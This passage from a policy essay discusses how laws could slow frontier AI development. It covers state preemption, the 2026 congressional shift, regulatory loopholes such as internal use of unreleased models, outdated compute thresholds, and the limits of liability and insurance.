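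Federal preemption matters for the pace of AI mainly because it would limit what states might do next. Cancelling SB 53 would deprive the public of information but would hardly speed up development. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a waiting period imposed by the state could affect much of frontier AI development in the United States, and preemption would rule out such a law.

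In November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, beginning in January 2027. Johnson reports that a backlash against AI and data centres helped define the election, and that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

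A Democratic Congress will probably not preempt state AI laws without offering something in return. But Trump can veto a law that limits the pace of AI development, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. A compromise that combines some federal safety requirements with limited preemption is more likely, and its details would determine whether it slowed any developers.

### What a law adds to an agreement

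An agreement covers only the companies that sign it. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord, but a federal law would apply to them as well. Such a law would also solve the antitrust problem.

A law can also change what a company gains by defecting, as the penalty did in the repeated game. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should accept any delay it can, whatever its rivals do. But a company that disagrees with him may still accept a longer wait if the law imposes the same wait on its rivals.

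The main disadvantage of laws is that they take a long time, whereas a company can start a voluntary wait immediately. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models more than five years later. Amodei said in June that governments' early actions were already at least a year behind the technology.

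Laws also have limited force abroad. The EU can set conditions for any company that sells there, but it cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing there. The AI Futures Project argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. This would make acting alone less of a disadvantage, but an international agreement would probably still be necessary.

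### Could companies get around it?

Large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams, so a demanding law could protect them from smaller rivals. This is the usual worry about regulatory capture, and California's revenue threshold largely addresses it. A start-up that earns $20 million a year is exempt from the heaviest duties, even if it trains a very large model. But this means a small company with enough borrowed computing power could build a dangerous model without meeting those duties.

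Companies can also capture regulators after a law has passed, when the regulators depend on them for information or hope to work for them. A fixed waiting period is harder for companies to influence than a judgement about safety, because anyone who knows when a model finished training can check whether the period has ended. Officials would still have to decide which models the wait covered.

The most obvious loophole in rules about releases is that developers can still use unreleased models internally. SB 53 requires large developers to report on this use but does not prevent it. Amodei's November plan would cover internal use, and embedded evaluators could check the records of which models had run which research tasks. A company might hide a small experiment from them but would have much more trouble hiding months of work by thousands of agents.

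Companies could also move abroad to avoid a law. They can send a training method to another country in seconds, but they cannot move data centres and large research teams nearly as quickly, and they may need a licence to export advanced American chips. A law could also forbid companies to sell a model in the United States if they had trained it elsewhere without following the rules. Few companies could afford to lose their American customers. Smaller markets have less leverage. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU because it considered the rules there unpredictable.

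The hardest problem may be that technical limits go out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would fall below California's threshold in a little over two years, although it would be just as dangerous. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. Amodei would instead let an agency lengthen the waiting period itself. That would be much faster but would give officials more power to favour one company over another, so courts would need to be able to review their decisions quickly.

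### Making companies pay for harm

Liability could slow a careless company without requiring anyone to approve its models. If a company had to pay for the damage its AI caused, it would have a reason to run another month of tests whenever the tests cost less than the harm they were likely to prevent. Unlike David Sacks, Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and thinks people should still be able to sue a company that complies with the regulation but fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees.

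Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion risks causing $5 trillion of damage, it stands to lose only a tenth of that amount. If it expects the disaster to bankrupt it anyway, making the disaster worse would cost it nothing more.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for some of the risk in advance. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. A fair premium would be $20 million a year, and an insurer could halve it if better safeguards halved the risk. The insurer would have its own reason to inspect the company, and a competitor with worse safeguards would pay more.

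But insurers set prices by studying past losses, and nobody has records of AI catastrophes. They might refuse to cover the worst risks or charge so much that only the richest companies could continue. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, because private insurers would not cover a major accident. In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act therefore limited reactor operators' total liability while requiring them to carry insurance. The Act helped the nuclear industry grow, so an AI law that copied the limit could encourage the race.
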